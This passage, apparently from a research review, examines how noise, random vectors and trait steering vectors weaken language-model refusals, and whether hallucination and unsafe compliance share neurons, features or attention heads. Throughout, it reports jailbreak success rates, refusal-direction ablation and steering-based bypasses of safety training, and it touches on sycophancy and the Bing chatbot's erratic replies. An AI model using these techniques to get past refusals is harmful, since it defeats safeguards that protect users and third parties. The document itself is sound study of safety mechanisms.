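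Even without noise, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 gave unsafe answers about 70% of the time, so noise had few refusals to remove. Qwen2.5 7B was another exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output, with no harmful stage in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmlessness had embedded its refusals more deeply, but they did not test this.

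The choice of noise levels also limits the results. Shahani and Scheutz first ran single trials to find levels that changed the score but left the text readable. They therefore showed that most of these models have a range in which refusals fail while the text is still readable, but a disturbance of arbitrary strength might miss it. The range can be narrow, as with Qwen2, whose rate fell from 26.3% to 18.8% when σ rose only from 0.00325 to 0.0035.

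Despite their very small p-values, the statistical tests do not show how much the effect would vary with other prompts. The 12 trials repeated the noise on the same prompts, and the rate without noise was identical in all of them. Llama Guard 2 may also label incoherent text as harmful, so the researchers checked responses by hand to reduce this problem.

They also claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but their experiment involved no safety training. They trained the base version of Gemma 2B on school mathematics, and "deeper" meant more training examples or more passes through them. More training helped at first, but under strong noise all the versions performed about equally well. The result therefore does not contradict Qi and colleagues, whose deeper training taught a model to recover after a harmful opening.

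#### Competence under noise

Noise reduces competence as well as refusals, but possibly by less. At a σ of 0.009, Llama-3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 21.6% of the time, up from 1%. At the same σ, the related DeepSeek model solved an average of 1.4 out of 15 competition mathematics problems, down from 4. If Llama's competence at harmful tasks fell in the same proportion, to 35% of its original level, the harmful work it completed would change from

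0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to 0.216 × 0.35 ≈ 0.076.

That is more than a sevenfold increase. In the long-padding experiments, by contrast, the loss of competence cancelled most of the effect of fewer refusals. The estimate is rough because the problems are very hard, and the DeepSeek model left ten of them incomplete even without noise.

Noise may also remove refusals without causing confusion, since a model that gives a relevant answer has kept track of the request. Shahani and Scheutz did not test whether the disturbed models could still state their task.

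### Random directions and harmless steering

Steering with a random direction disturbs every token in the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, chose a random vector *v* of length one and added it to the activations at a single layer:

h ← h + αv.

They set the strength α between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of the activations at that layer, which makes models easier to compare. They tested 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful prompts. Llama3-8B complied in 17% of the vector-prompt combinations and Qwen2.5-7B in 10%. Their judge counted incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so garbled text is unlikely to explain these rates.

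The result for Qwen2.5-7B weakens the idea that its training protects it from internal disturbance in general. A fixed vector pushes every token the same way, while some of the effect of changing noise may average out. The vector also leaves the other layers free of added noise, which might keep the text coherent at strengths that affect refusals.

With one test prompt, Llama3-8B complied most often when the researchers disturbed layers near the middle of the network, and far less often when they disturbed late layers. They suggest that safety mechanisms are most vulnerable at the stage where abstract concepts form. Very strong vectors were less effective because the model's text became incoherent. With the same prompt, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 4%, when the vector was as long as an average activation.

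Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components that people can often match to concepts. In their preprint, these features raised compliance by two to four points more than random vectors did. One feature, labelled "brand identity", overcame refusals on 49 of the 100 prompts. A later abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel*, on the ICLR website, lowers the range for random vectors from 2–27% to 1–13% and describes the features as having "comparable harmful potential". The revised figures are probably more reliable, and they remove most of the evidence that a meaningful direction does more damage than a random one of the same strength.

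Vectors that researchers build to control a particular trait can have larger effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) took pairs of prompts that were identical except for an answer showing the trait or its opposite, and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. Steering a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak. This was an extreme case. Vectors typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points when the prompts contained no attack, and some made the models safer.

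*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors learned from harmless data, such as one for producing JSON output, can weaken refusals. The vectors made refusal phrases less likely in the first few tokens and moved the model's representation of harmful prompts closer to that of harmless ones. This fits the theory that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with strength in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, they trained the model to write insecure code, then used the average change in its activations to steer the original version. Among answers that a judge rated as coherent, harmful ones on unrelated subjects became more common as the strength increased, then less common as the text degenerated. The steering vector came from training on bad behaviour,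 so this test is less neutral than adding random noise, but there was again a range of strengths at which the model stopped refusing and still wrote coherently.

An older experiment helps explain how such a range can exist. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues added a vector to GPT-2-XL that made it write about weddings but had a negligible effect on its answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-2-XL is a base model without trained refusals, so the experiment shows only that a model can keep its knowledge while steering changes its behaviour.

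### Does noise cancel the refusal direction?

Removing a single direction from the activations can stop a model refusing, but the geometry makes it less likely that noise works by cancelling that direction.

An activation in Llama-3 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. The noise vector ε has one random entry for each, and the square of each entry averages σ². Its length is therefore about

‖ε‖ ≈ √(4096 × σ²) = 64σ.

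Now let *r* be a refusal direction of length one. The component of the noise along *r* is the sum of the products rᵢεᵢ. Since the squares of the rᵢ add up to one, its standard deviation is

√(Σ rᵢ²σ²) = σ.

The noise's component along the refusal direction *r* is therefore typically about one sixty-fourth of the noise's length. At a σ of 0.0075, the noise added at each layer has a length of about 0.48, but typically moves the activation by only about 0.0075 along *r*. This movement is as likely to strengthen the refusal as to weaken it. Adding independent noise at many layers doesn't change the ratio between the component along *r* and the total length.

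Such a small push could still matter if refusals depended on a very small margin. Suppose a model refuses when its activation is past a threshold along *r*, and normally clears that threshold by a margin *m*. If the noise along *r* has standard deviation *s*, it will push the activation below the threshold with probability

Φ(−m / s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. To produce the 32% rate in Llama-3 8B, *m* would have to be about 0.47*s*, which is less than 1% of the length of the noise. The margin could be larger if the noise had several chances to change the decision, as it may when it varies with each token. Shahani and Scheutz did not measure these margins, so cancellation remains possible, but it would mean that refusals are extremely delicate.

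#### Dilution

Noise could also weaken the refusal signal by shrinking it, because many models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose an experimenter adds a random vector twice as long as the original activation. With so many dimensions, the two vectors are nearly at right angles, so their sum is about √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks everything in the original activation, including any refusal signal, to about 45% of its former size.

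In an invented example, the refusal signal is 20% of the activation's length, and rescaling reduces it to about 9%. The random vector's component along the refusal direction typically adds or subtracts about 1.4% after rescaling, so dilution has a much larger effect than cancellation.

Dilution cannot explain why some random vectors work and others do not, because all random vectors of a given length dilute the signal by about the same amount. On Korznikov and colleagues' single test prompt, Llama3-8B complied under only 8% of the vectors, even at the most effective strength. Cancellation could explain this difference, but the vectors that work should then succeed on many prompts, because they oppose the same refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that overcame one refusal was often barely more likely than average to overcome another. Perhaps each vector disrupts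 whatever the model uses to recognise a particular request as harmful, but the experiments do not test this.

#### Steering vectors that do overlap with refusal

Cancellation is a much better explanation for trait vectors than for random ones, because trait vectors can overlap strongly with the refusal direction. Researchers measure this overlap by cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with a fixed direction is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A trait vector with a similarity of −0.3 would be about 19 times as far from zero.

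Li and colleagues found that this overlap predicted how a vector changed the success of a simple jailbreak. It accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect between vectors in five of the six models, but there was almost no relationship in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced its effect on safety, which is good evidence that the overlap was one cause of that effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* likewise attributes the damage to a component of the vector that contributes little to its intended purpose.

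Refusal can therefore weaken for different internal reasons. A trait vector may directly oppose the refusal direction, while random noise seems to act mostly through the thousands of other directions.

### Whether prompts can reach the same states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, text almost certainly cannot put a model in exactly the same internal states as these experiments do. This limits what the experiments can show about confusing prompts.

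Their argument starts from the fact that prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so someone could in principle list every possible prompt. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one point in the space of possible activations. These points leave most of the space empty, and the probability that a steering vector moves an activation exactly onto one of them is zero. This holds for random vectors and for those usually built from differences between average activations. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match would almost certainly end at the next.

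An exact match is a very strict requirement, though, and a prompt might come close enough to a steered state to have the same effect. Similarly, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 almost certainly has infinitely many decimal places, but rounding it to six makes little practical difference. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches open. Their proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, although Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a heavily rounded model.

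The researchers tested three models with roughly one billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, because even the nearest token produced activations far from the steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest tokens anyway, this usually recovered the original prompt, which the model answered normally.

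This method considers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones containing up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply. But its activations moved further from the steered state as the number of examples grew, so the prompts apparently produced similar behaviour through a different internal process. The search covered only a few kinds of prompt, and others might bring the activations closer to the steered state.

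A model can also resist attacks through prompts but remain vulnerable to steering. A simple text-based attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B 92.8% of the time, but never on a version trained to withstand internal disturbance. Steering still overcame that version's refusals 91% of the time. The researchers measured success by searching for certain phrases, so these rates may overstate how often the models produced useful harmful output, but the contrast is large.

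Text alone can still produce unusual internal states. For example, long repetition can give later tokens the very large activations normally found only on the first token. To test whether such states weaken refusals, researchers could record how a confusing prompt changes a model's activations, then add the same change while the model reads an ordinary harmful request. As a control, they would need to repeat the test with random vectors of the same magnitude. If the recorded change reduced refusals more than the random vectors did, the state produced by the confusing text would be a likely cause.

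## Whether hallucination and unsafe compliance share internal parts

Random disturbance can weaken refusals without acting on any particular part of a model, so it cannot show whether hallucination and unsafe compliance have a common cause. If they do, the same neurons, attention heads or directions in activation space should contribute to both, and changing those parts should change both. Experiments seem to conflict on this. One group reported more harmful compliance after amplifying neurons that predict hallucination, while another found more after steering a model away from hallucination.

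### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes a model's wrong answers from its right ones. They used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten answers to each question. To exclude questions where the result depended on chance, they kept 1,000 that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever saying it did not know. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that stated the supposed fact.

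Each neuron in an MLP adds its own vector to the output of its layer. Gao and colleagues measured the contribution of neuron *j* at token *t* as

c(j, t) = ‖h(j, t)‖ / ‖h(t)‖,

where h(j, t) is the neuron's vector and h(t) is the MLP's whole output. If the output has length 10 and the neuron's vector has length 0.2, the neuron contributes 2%. The measure shows how much a neuron adds but ignores the direction in which it pushes. The researchers averaged it over the answer tokens, and separately over all other tokens.

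They then trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else:

P(hallucination) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …).

Here xⱼ is the average contribution of neuron *j*, θⱼ is its weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the classifier's error plus a penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. (One formula in the paper marks right answers as the positive cases, which looks like a mistake because it contradicts the rest of the method.) About 35 of Gemma-3-4B's 348,160 neurons are H-neurons.

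The table compares classifiers built on H-neurons with classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. Half of the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | TriviaQA, H-neurons | TriviaQA, random | Invented entities, H-neurons | Invented entities, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
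| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The last two columns come from questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Gemma-3-27B's H-neurons did very well on these questions, but Llama-3.1-8B's did worse than guessing. This doesn't fit the researchers' description of H-neurons as robust across all the tests. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons reached 80.9%, so neurons almost anywhere in the model carried much of the signal.

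#### What the neurons might represent

All 2,000 training examples are answers rather than refusals, so the classifier learned to tell wrong answers from right ones but never had to tell answering from declining. H-neurons might respond to missing knowledge, to a readiness to answer in spite of it, or to both. Gao and colleagues favour readiness to answer, which they call over-compliance. This would connect hallucination with unsafe compliance, because a tendency to put satisfying the user first would lead a model both to invent facts and to help with harmful requests.

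The H-neurons seem to predate safety training. The researchers' classifiers still predicted wrong answers better than chance when applied to the corresponding base models. In most of the models, later training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. If H-neurons drive over-compliance, safety training has to compete with a tendency that was already there. That would be a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and it would not require confusion, because an over-compliant model is still doing its task.

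### Scaling the neurons

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples its activation. They measured compliance in four tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
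| FaithEval | A passage containing fabricated information, with a question about it | Giving the answer in the passage |
| Sycophancy | A user's doubt about an answer that was correct | Changing to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | One of 390 harmful questions inside a jailbreak template | An answer that GPT-4o judges harmful |

Compliance generally rose with α in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 added about 9 points to compliance in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The averages combine all four tests, so they do not show how much harmful compliance rose.

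The jailbreak test also limits the result because it put every harmful question inside a template designed to defeat refusals. Scaling the H-neurons may therefore only have made an existing direct attack more effective. The experiment did not include plain harmful requests, which would show whether scaling can weaken a refusal without such a template.

#### The missing control

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection, but they don't report scaling random neurons. Adding random directions to a model's activations can also make it comply with harmful requests, so without this control, general fragility could explain at least part of the rise in the jailbreak test.

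Two results suggest that general fragility is not the whole explanation. Silencing H-neurons tended to reduce compliance, whereas damage alone should weaken refusals whether activations are raised or lowered. FaithEval also requires the model to find a particular answer in a passage, so a damaged model should score lower, but scores rose with α. Still, raising and lowering the activations of any set of neurons will often have opposite effects if the change is small enough. Amplifying random neurons should reduce compliance about as often as it increases it, so the chance that six independent models would all show an increase is 1 in 64. This makes pure chance unlikely but does not rule out a general effect of amplifying active neurons.

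A good control would match more than the number of neurons. Multiplying an activation by α changes the layer's output by

(α − 1) × h(j, t),

so tripling a nearly silent neuron does almost nothing. Suppose each H-neuron contributes 2% of its layer's output and each random neuron 0.2%. Tripling both sets would then disturb the model about ten times as much through the H-neurons. The random neurons should therefore come from the same layers and make similar contributions, and the experimenter should try many sets of them.

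The response was also uneven: in some models, compliance on false premises and jailbreaks dropped at intermediate values of α before rising again, while Gemma-3-4B became more sycophantic at first and then less so. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range. If so, some of the increases may have the same cause as the drops, and a linear fit would make the neurons' effect on behaviour look simpler than it is.

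#### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have confirmed that small sets of neurons can predict wrong answers, but they provide much less evidence that those neurons control hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled H-neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3 and included a control with random neurons. Neither silencing nor amplifying the H-neurons significantly changed the hallucination rate. Silencing them raised it by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers in 3,600. The control neurons were drawn from the whole model, so scaling them was probably a weaker disturbance than scaling the H-neurons, but this matters little because neither had a significant effect.

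Vaddi and Vaddi also trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including law, finance and computer code. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. However, some of the drop could come from differences in answer format between tasks, or from counting every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudged sentiment in financial news.

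Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.974 on biomedical questions. They then silenced Gemma's nine selected neurons and compared its accuracy with that of the unmodified model.

| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | Share of correct answers |
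|---|---|
| Normal | 49.6% |
| Selected neurons silenced | 47.2% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% |

The researchers take the fall in accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% as support for a causal role, but silencing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate. The result for random neurons differed by only one point, or five questions in 500, and the significance test compared silencing with the normal model rather than with the random control. The neurons probably help the model answer questions, but this experiment does not show that they produce false answers.

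The selected neurons were also not unique. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three question sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty on weights tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found a similar redundancy in medical hallucination. Selected neurons predicted hallucination better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed alike at about 300. Information about hallucination therefore seems to be spread across many neurons, which makes it less surprising that silencing a few of them changes little.

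None of these follow-ups measured harmful compliance, and Vaddi and Vaddi note that the neurons might affect compliance without affecting factual accuracy. If so, the case for a shared mechanism would be weaker, because the neurons would predict hallucination and influence compliance without causing hallucination. Naming neurons after a behaviour can also mislead. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), doubling ten "sycophancy neurons" in Qwen3-4B raised its rate of correcting false premises from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts, so neurons associated with a fault can evidently help to prevent it.

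Researchers could also look for direct overlap between H-neurons and neurons that support refusal. Zhao, Ke and Huang (2026), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, report that adjusting safety-related neurons let harmful requests succeed more than 97% of the time on average. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, found neurons that several kinds of attack exploit. Any comparison of these neurons with H-neurons would have to account for chance overlap. Cavus and colleagues cite earlier work in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behaviour, and a set that size would include about two of Gemma-3-4B's 35 H-neurons by chance.

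### How recognising a name can cause an invented answer

Circuit studies give a more detailed account of one kind of hallucination. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. By default, the model responds to factual questions by saying that it cannot answer. When a question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features in the model's activations suppress this default, and it answers.

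The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. Recognising the name still suppresses the default refusal, so the model answers without the information it needs and may hallucinate. This is one reason a model may decline to discuss a person it has never encountered, yet invent a detail about someone slightly famous.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in the small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model gave at least two correct facts about something, they counted it as known, and if every answer was wrong, they counted it as unknown. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature by

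separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

or the reverse for features that detect unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Michael Joordan" as unknown, while another responded to "Michael Jordan" as known.

The researchers tested these features on the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown things. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it made up an answer about a player who does not exist. When they removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. The larger Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern less strongly.

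Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength, an important control because the steering vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation. They also found part of the mechanism. The unknown-name feature reduces attention from the heads that normally fetch facts about the name. Together, the control and this partial mechanism make the causal case for these features stronger than the case for H-neurons.

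The two studies are hard to combine. The known-name feature suppresses a refusal and lets the model invent facts, which fits over-compliance. But H-neurons are more active when the model does not know the answer, and so is the unknown-name feature, which makes models decline to answer. If H-neurons mainly signalled unfamiliarity, amplifying them should have made the models more cautious. H-neurons and the name features may have different functions, but researchers would have to record both in the same model to find out.

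#### Two kinds of refusal

Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request. Ferrando and colleagues asked harmless questions and counted only replies that gave a lack of information or access as the reason for not answering. Their results therefore show that internal features can turn a "don't know" response into a hallucination, but not that the same features can turn a safety refusal into compliance.

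The two refusals have different triggers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes evidence that later training builds a general "harmful requests" feature out of features for specific harmful requests learned in pre-training. Familiarity with a name should not switch this feature off. The two circuits might still share a later stage, where the model begins to produce the words of a refusal. To test this, a researcher could strengthen the known-name feature while the model reads a plain harmful request. If the model then complied more often than when random features were strengthened by the same amount, the circuits would share a stage that matters for safety.

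The same work analyses a jailbreak in which the attacker first tricks the model into starting its answer. The model may then recognise the harm only after it has passed the opening tokens, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. A confused model could fail in the same way if it began by continuing what seemed to be its own earlier text and recognised the nature of the request only as it wrote. It would still need to work out the request correctly, which is less likely if it has lost track of the whole task.

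### Registering harm and refusing

Most research on the internal causes of refusal builds on work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last token before the model's answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless ones.

To remove it, a researcher scales *r* to length one and subtracts whatever part of the activation *h* lies along it:

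h ← h − (h · r) r.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing the refusal direction from a model's weights makes it comply with harmful requests without making it less useful. Adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

It was unclear what the direction represents. The usual comparison of harmful and harmless instructions does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because models normally refuse the harmful ones and accept the harmless ones. Without the direction, a model might no longer detect harm, or it might detect harm and comply anyway.

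Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where a model had mistakenly accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. They examined the model's internal representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it, which marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they resembled accepted harmless ones. The representations therefore depended more on harmfulness at the first position and more on the decision to refuse at the second.

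A more direct test added a question to each instruction asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, "No" is correct but also sounds like a refusal. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should therefore change the reply to "Certainly", while adding one that only encourages refusal should leave it at "No". The direction from the end of the instruction changed the reply to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

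#### Which of the two fails

This separation makes it possible to ask why a model complied with a particular harmful request. Zhao and colleagues gave each request a harmfulness score,

score = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where *h* is the activation at the end of the instruction and the two μ terms are averages for harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the score over all layers. A positive score means that the request looked more like a harmful one to the model. The table shows how often this was the case for harmful prompts that had already got past the models' refusals.

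| Harmful prompts that the model accepted | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| With an optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| With persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Inside a jailbreak template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

When a suffix led the models to comply, they nearly always represented the request as harmful but still failed to refuse. When persuasion led Llama 2 to comply, it failed to represent the request as harmful in more than half of cases, so an argument can apparently change how a model represents a request as well as whether it refuses. Both failures also occurred with plain requests that involved no attack. These shares are approximate because the researchers set the threshold at zero without establishing that it was the best choice, and some negative scores may result from a poor threshold rather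 than a failure to represent harm.

Zhao and colleagues did not test confused models, but their method would be well suited to doing so. If confusion makes a model miss the harm, the score at the end of the instruction should fall. If confusion instead stops the model from acting on harm it has registered, the score should stay high while the refusal signal at the end of the template weakens. For requests whose meaning emerges only during the answer, researchers would need to repeat the measurement as the model writes, since a model with a low score at the start could still recognise the harm later.

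One of their results suggests how confusion could separate the two. When they removed the template tokens after the user's instruction but left the instruction unchanged, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. A model that misidentified whose turn it was might similarly detect harm but not refuse. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of the other outputs might continue the user's text rather than give harmful help.

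### When steering towards the truth weakens refusals

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, by Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, reports that two existing methods for making language models more truthful both raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If hallucination and unsafe compliance came from one tendency to over-comply, reducing hallucination should have strengthened refusals instead.

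The researchers then tried to capture hallucination in a single direction in the model's activations. They trained a small addition to the model that could shift activations only along that direction, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, paired with wrong answers. A positive strength pushed the model towards wrong answers, and a negative strength pushed it away. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

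| Strength | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Accuracy and unsafe answers rose together, but not at a constant rate. At a strength of −2, accuracy was 1.2 points above normal and unsafe answers were still rare. At −3, accuracy had risen by 5.8 points and refusals had begun to collapse.

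The bottom row is the most relevant to induced hallucination. Steering towards wrong answers reduced accuracy from 14.4% to 10.7% but did not increase unsafe answers. On AdvBench, unsafe answers fell from about four in 500 to one, which is too small a change to show that the model became safer. The result is limited evidence against the idea that making a model give false answers weakens its refusals, because the table includes only one strength in this direction and stronger steering might have had a different effect. The result also appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that amplifying neurons associated with hallucination increased harmful compliance.

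General disturbance could explain part of the trade-off, since random vectors can also weaken refusals, and the main results include no random direction of equal strength. The rise in accuracy may not rule this out. Damage normally makes a model less accurate, but this model started at only 14.4%. If the test was multiple-choice with four or five options, random guessing would score 20% to 25%, so a damaged model might also have improved.

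#### Shared attention heads

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to attention heads that support both hallucination and refusal. To find the first kind, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

influence = fall in log P(wrong answer) − fall in log P(right answer).

A positive value means the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers found refusal heads in the same way, by comparing refusals with harmful answers. The two sets overlapped, and steering towards the truth weakened the refusal heads. When they intervened on the 20 heads that overlapped most, the model gave many more unsafe answers.

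This intervention confirms that the heads support refusal, but the researchers had already selected them for that reason. It does not show that the heads' role in hallucination is related to the loss of safety. Intervening on 20 refusal heads that do not support wrong answers would be a useful comparison. One head can also carry several unrelated signals, so its roles in refusal and hallucination may be unrelated.

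Mahmoud and colleagues' own remedy suggests that the functions are at least partly separable. They used a sparse autoencoder to find refusal features within the overlapping heads, then trained the model on commonsense questions while protecting those features. At each step, they removed the part of the gradient *g* that would change the refusal features:

g′ = g − projection of g onto the refusal features.

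Ordinary training of a small addition to the model raised unsafe answers on AdvBench from 0.77% to 2.88%, while training with the protection lowered them to 0.58%. On one TruthfulQA measure, the protected model scored 36.5% and the original scored 34.8%. When 10% of the training data consisted of harmful examples, the protection reduced unsafe answers from 55.19% to 4.04%. Only the protected training used 200 harmful prompts from another benchmark, so some of the benefit may come from those prompts.

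### How remedies for hallucination can have opposite effects on safety

These results appear to contradict Jin and colleagues, who found that remedies for hallucination also reduced jailbreaks. The contradiction may come from treating hallucination as a single quantity. A model can give fewer wrong answers by declining more often or by getting more answers right, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

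| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 18 | 40 |
| After a remedy that makes it more cautious | 36 | 6 | 58 |
| After a remedy that makes it more forthcoming and more accurate | 75 | 6 | 19 |

Both remedies cut wrong answers from 18 to 6, but the first makes the model decline more often and the second makes it decline less often. If safety refusals rise and fall with the model's general readiness to decline, the first remedy will strengthen them and the second will weaken them. Over-compliance would then link hallucination to safety, but it would be only one of several causes of hallucination, so a remedy could reduce hallucination without reducing over-compliance.

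Mahmoud and colleagues' aims fit the forthcoming remedy. They define hallucination as giving false information despite having access to the correct facts, and they want truthful models to suppress as little harmless information as possible. One of their examples shows how easily this can turn into a readiness to answer anything. The original model refuses a loaded question about crime rates, while the "truthful" one replies with six statistics. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model made them up. The edit for truthfulness may therefore have made the model more likely to answer, and so to hallucinate, at least on this question.

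Jin and colleagues' models also gave more correct answers, so caution alone does not explain their results. Their remedies may have changed how the models processed images, which carried some of the attacks, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues changed text-only models in ways that affected what the models would say. The studies also used different models, attacks and tests of hallucination. Any of these differences might explain why the results conflict.

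To find the cause, researchers could apply both kinds of remedy to one model and record right, wrong and declined answers separately. They would also need to test plain harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and random interventions of equal strength. If refusals followed the rate of declined answers regardless of the rate of wrong ones, the model's readiness to answer would explain both sets of results. If refusals changed while the model remained as ready to decline harmless questions as before, the remedies would be acting on something more specific to harm. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score could then show whether the model had stopped detecting the harm or still detected it but no longer refused.

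## Confusion and lost instructions in deployed chatbots and agents

Companies and users have described chatbots and agents that lost track of a conversation, an instruction or a fact during ordinary work, without anyone altering their activations. These accounts lack controls, but they show which of these failures do damage outside the laboratory. In several cases the model lost an instruction that limited its actions but remained competent, whereas long padding in the experiments mostly made models less competent.

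### Long conversations with chatbots

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that, within days, journalists were describing replies that expressed anger, fear and confusion. In an exchange that the Washington Post recorded, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

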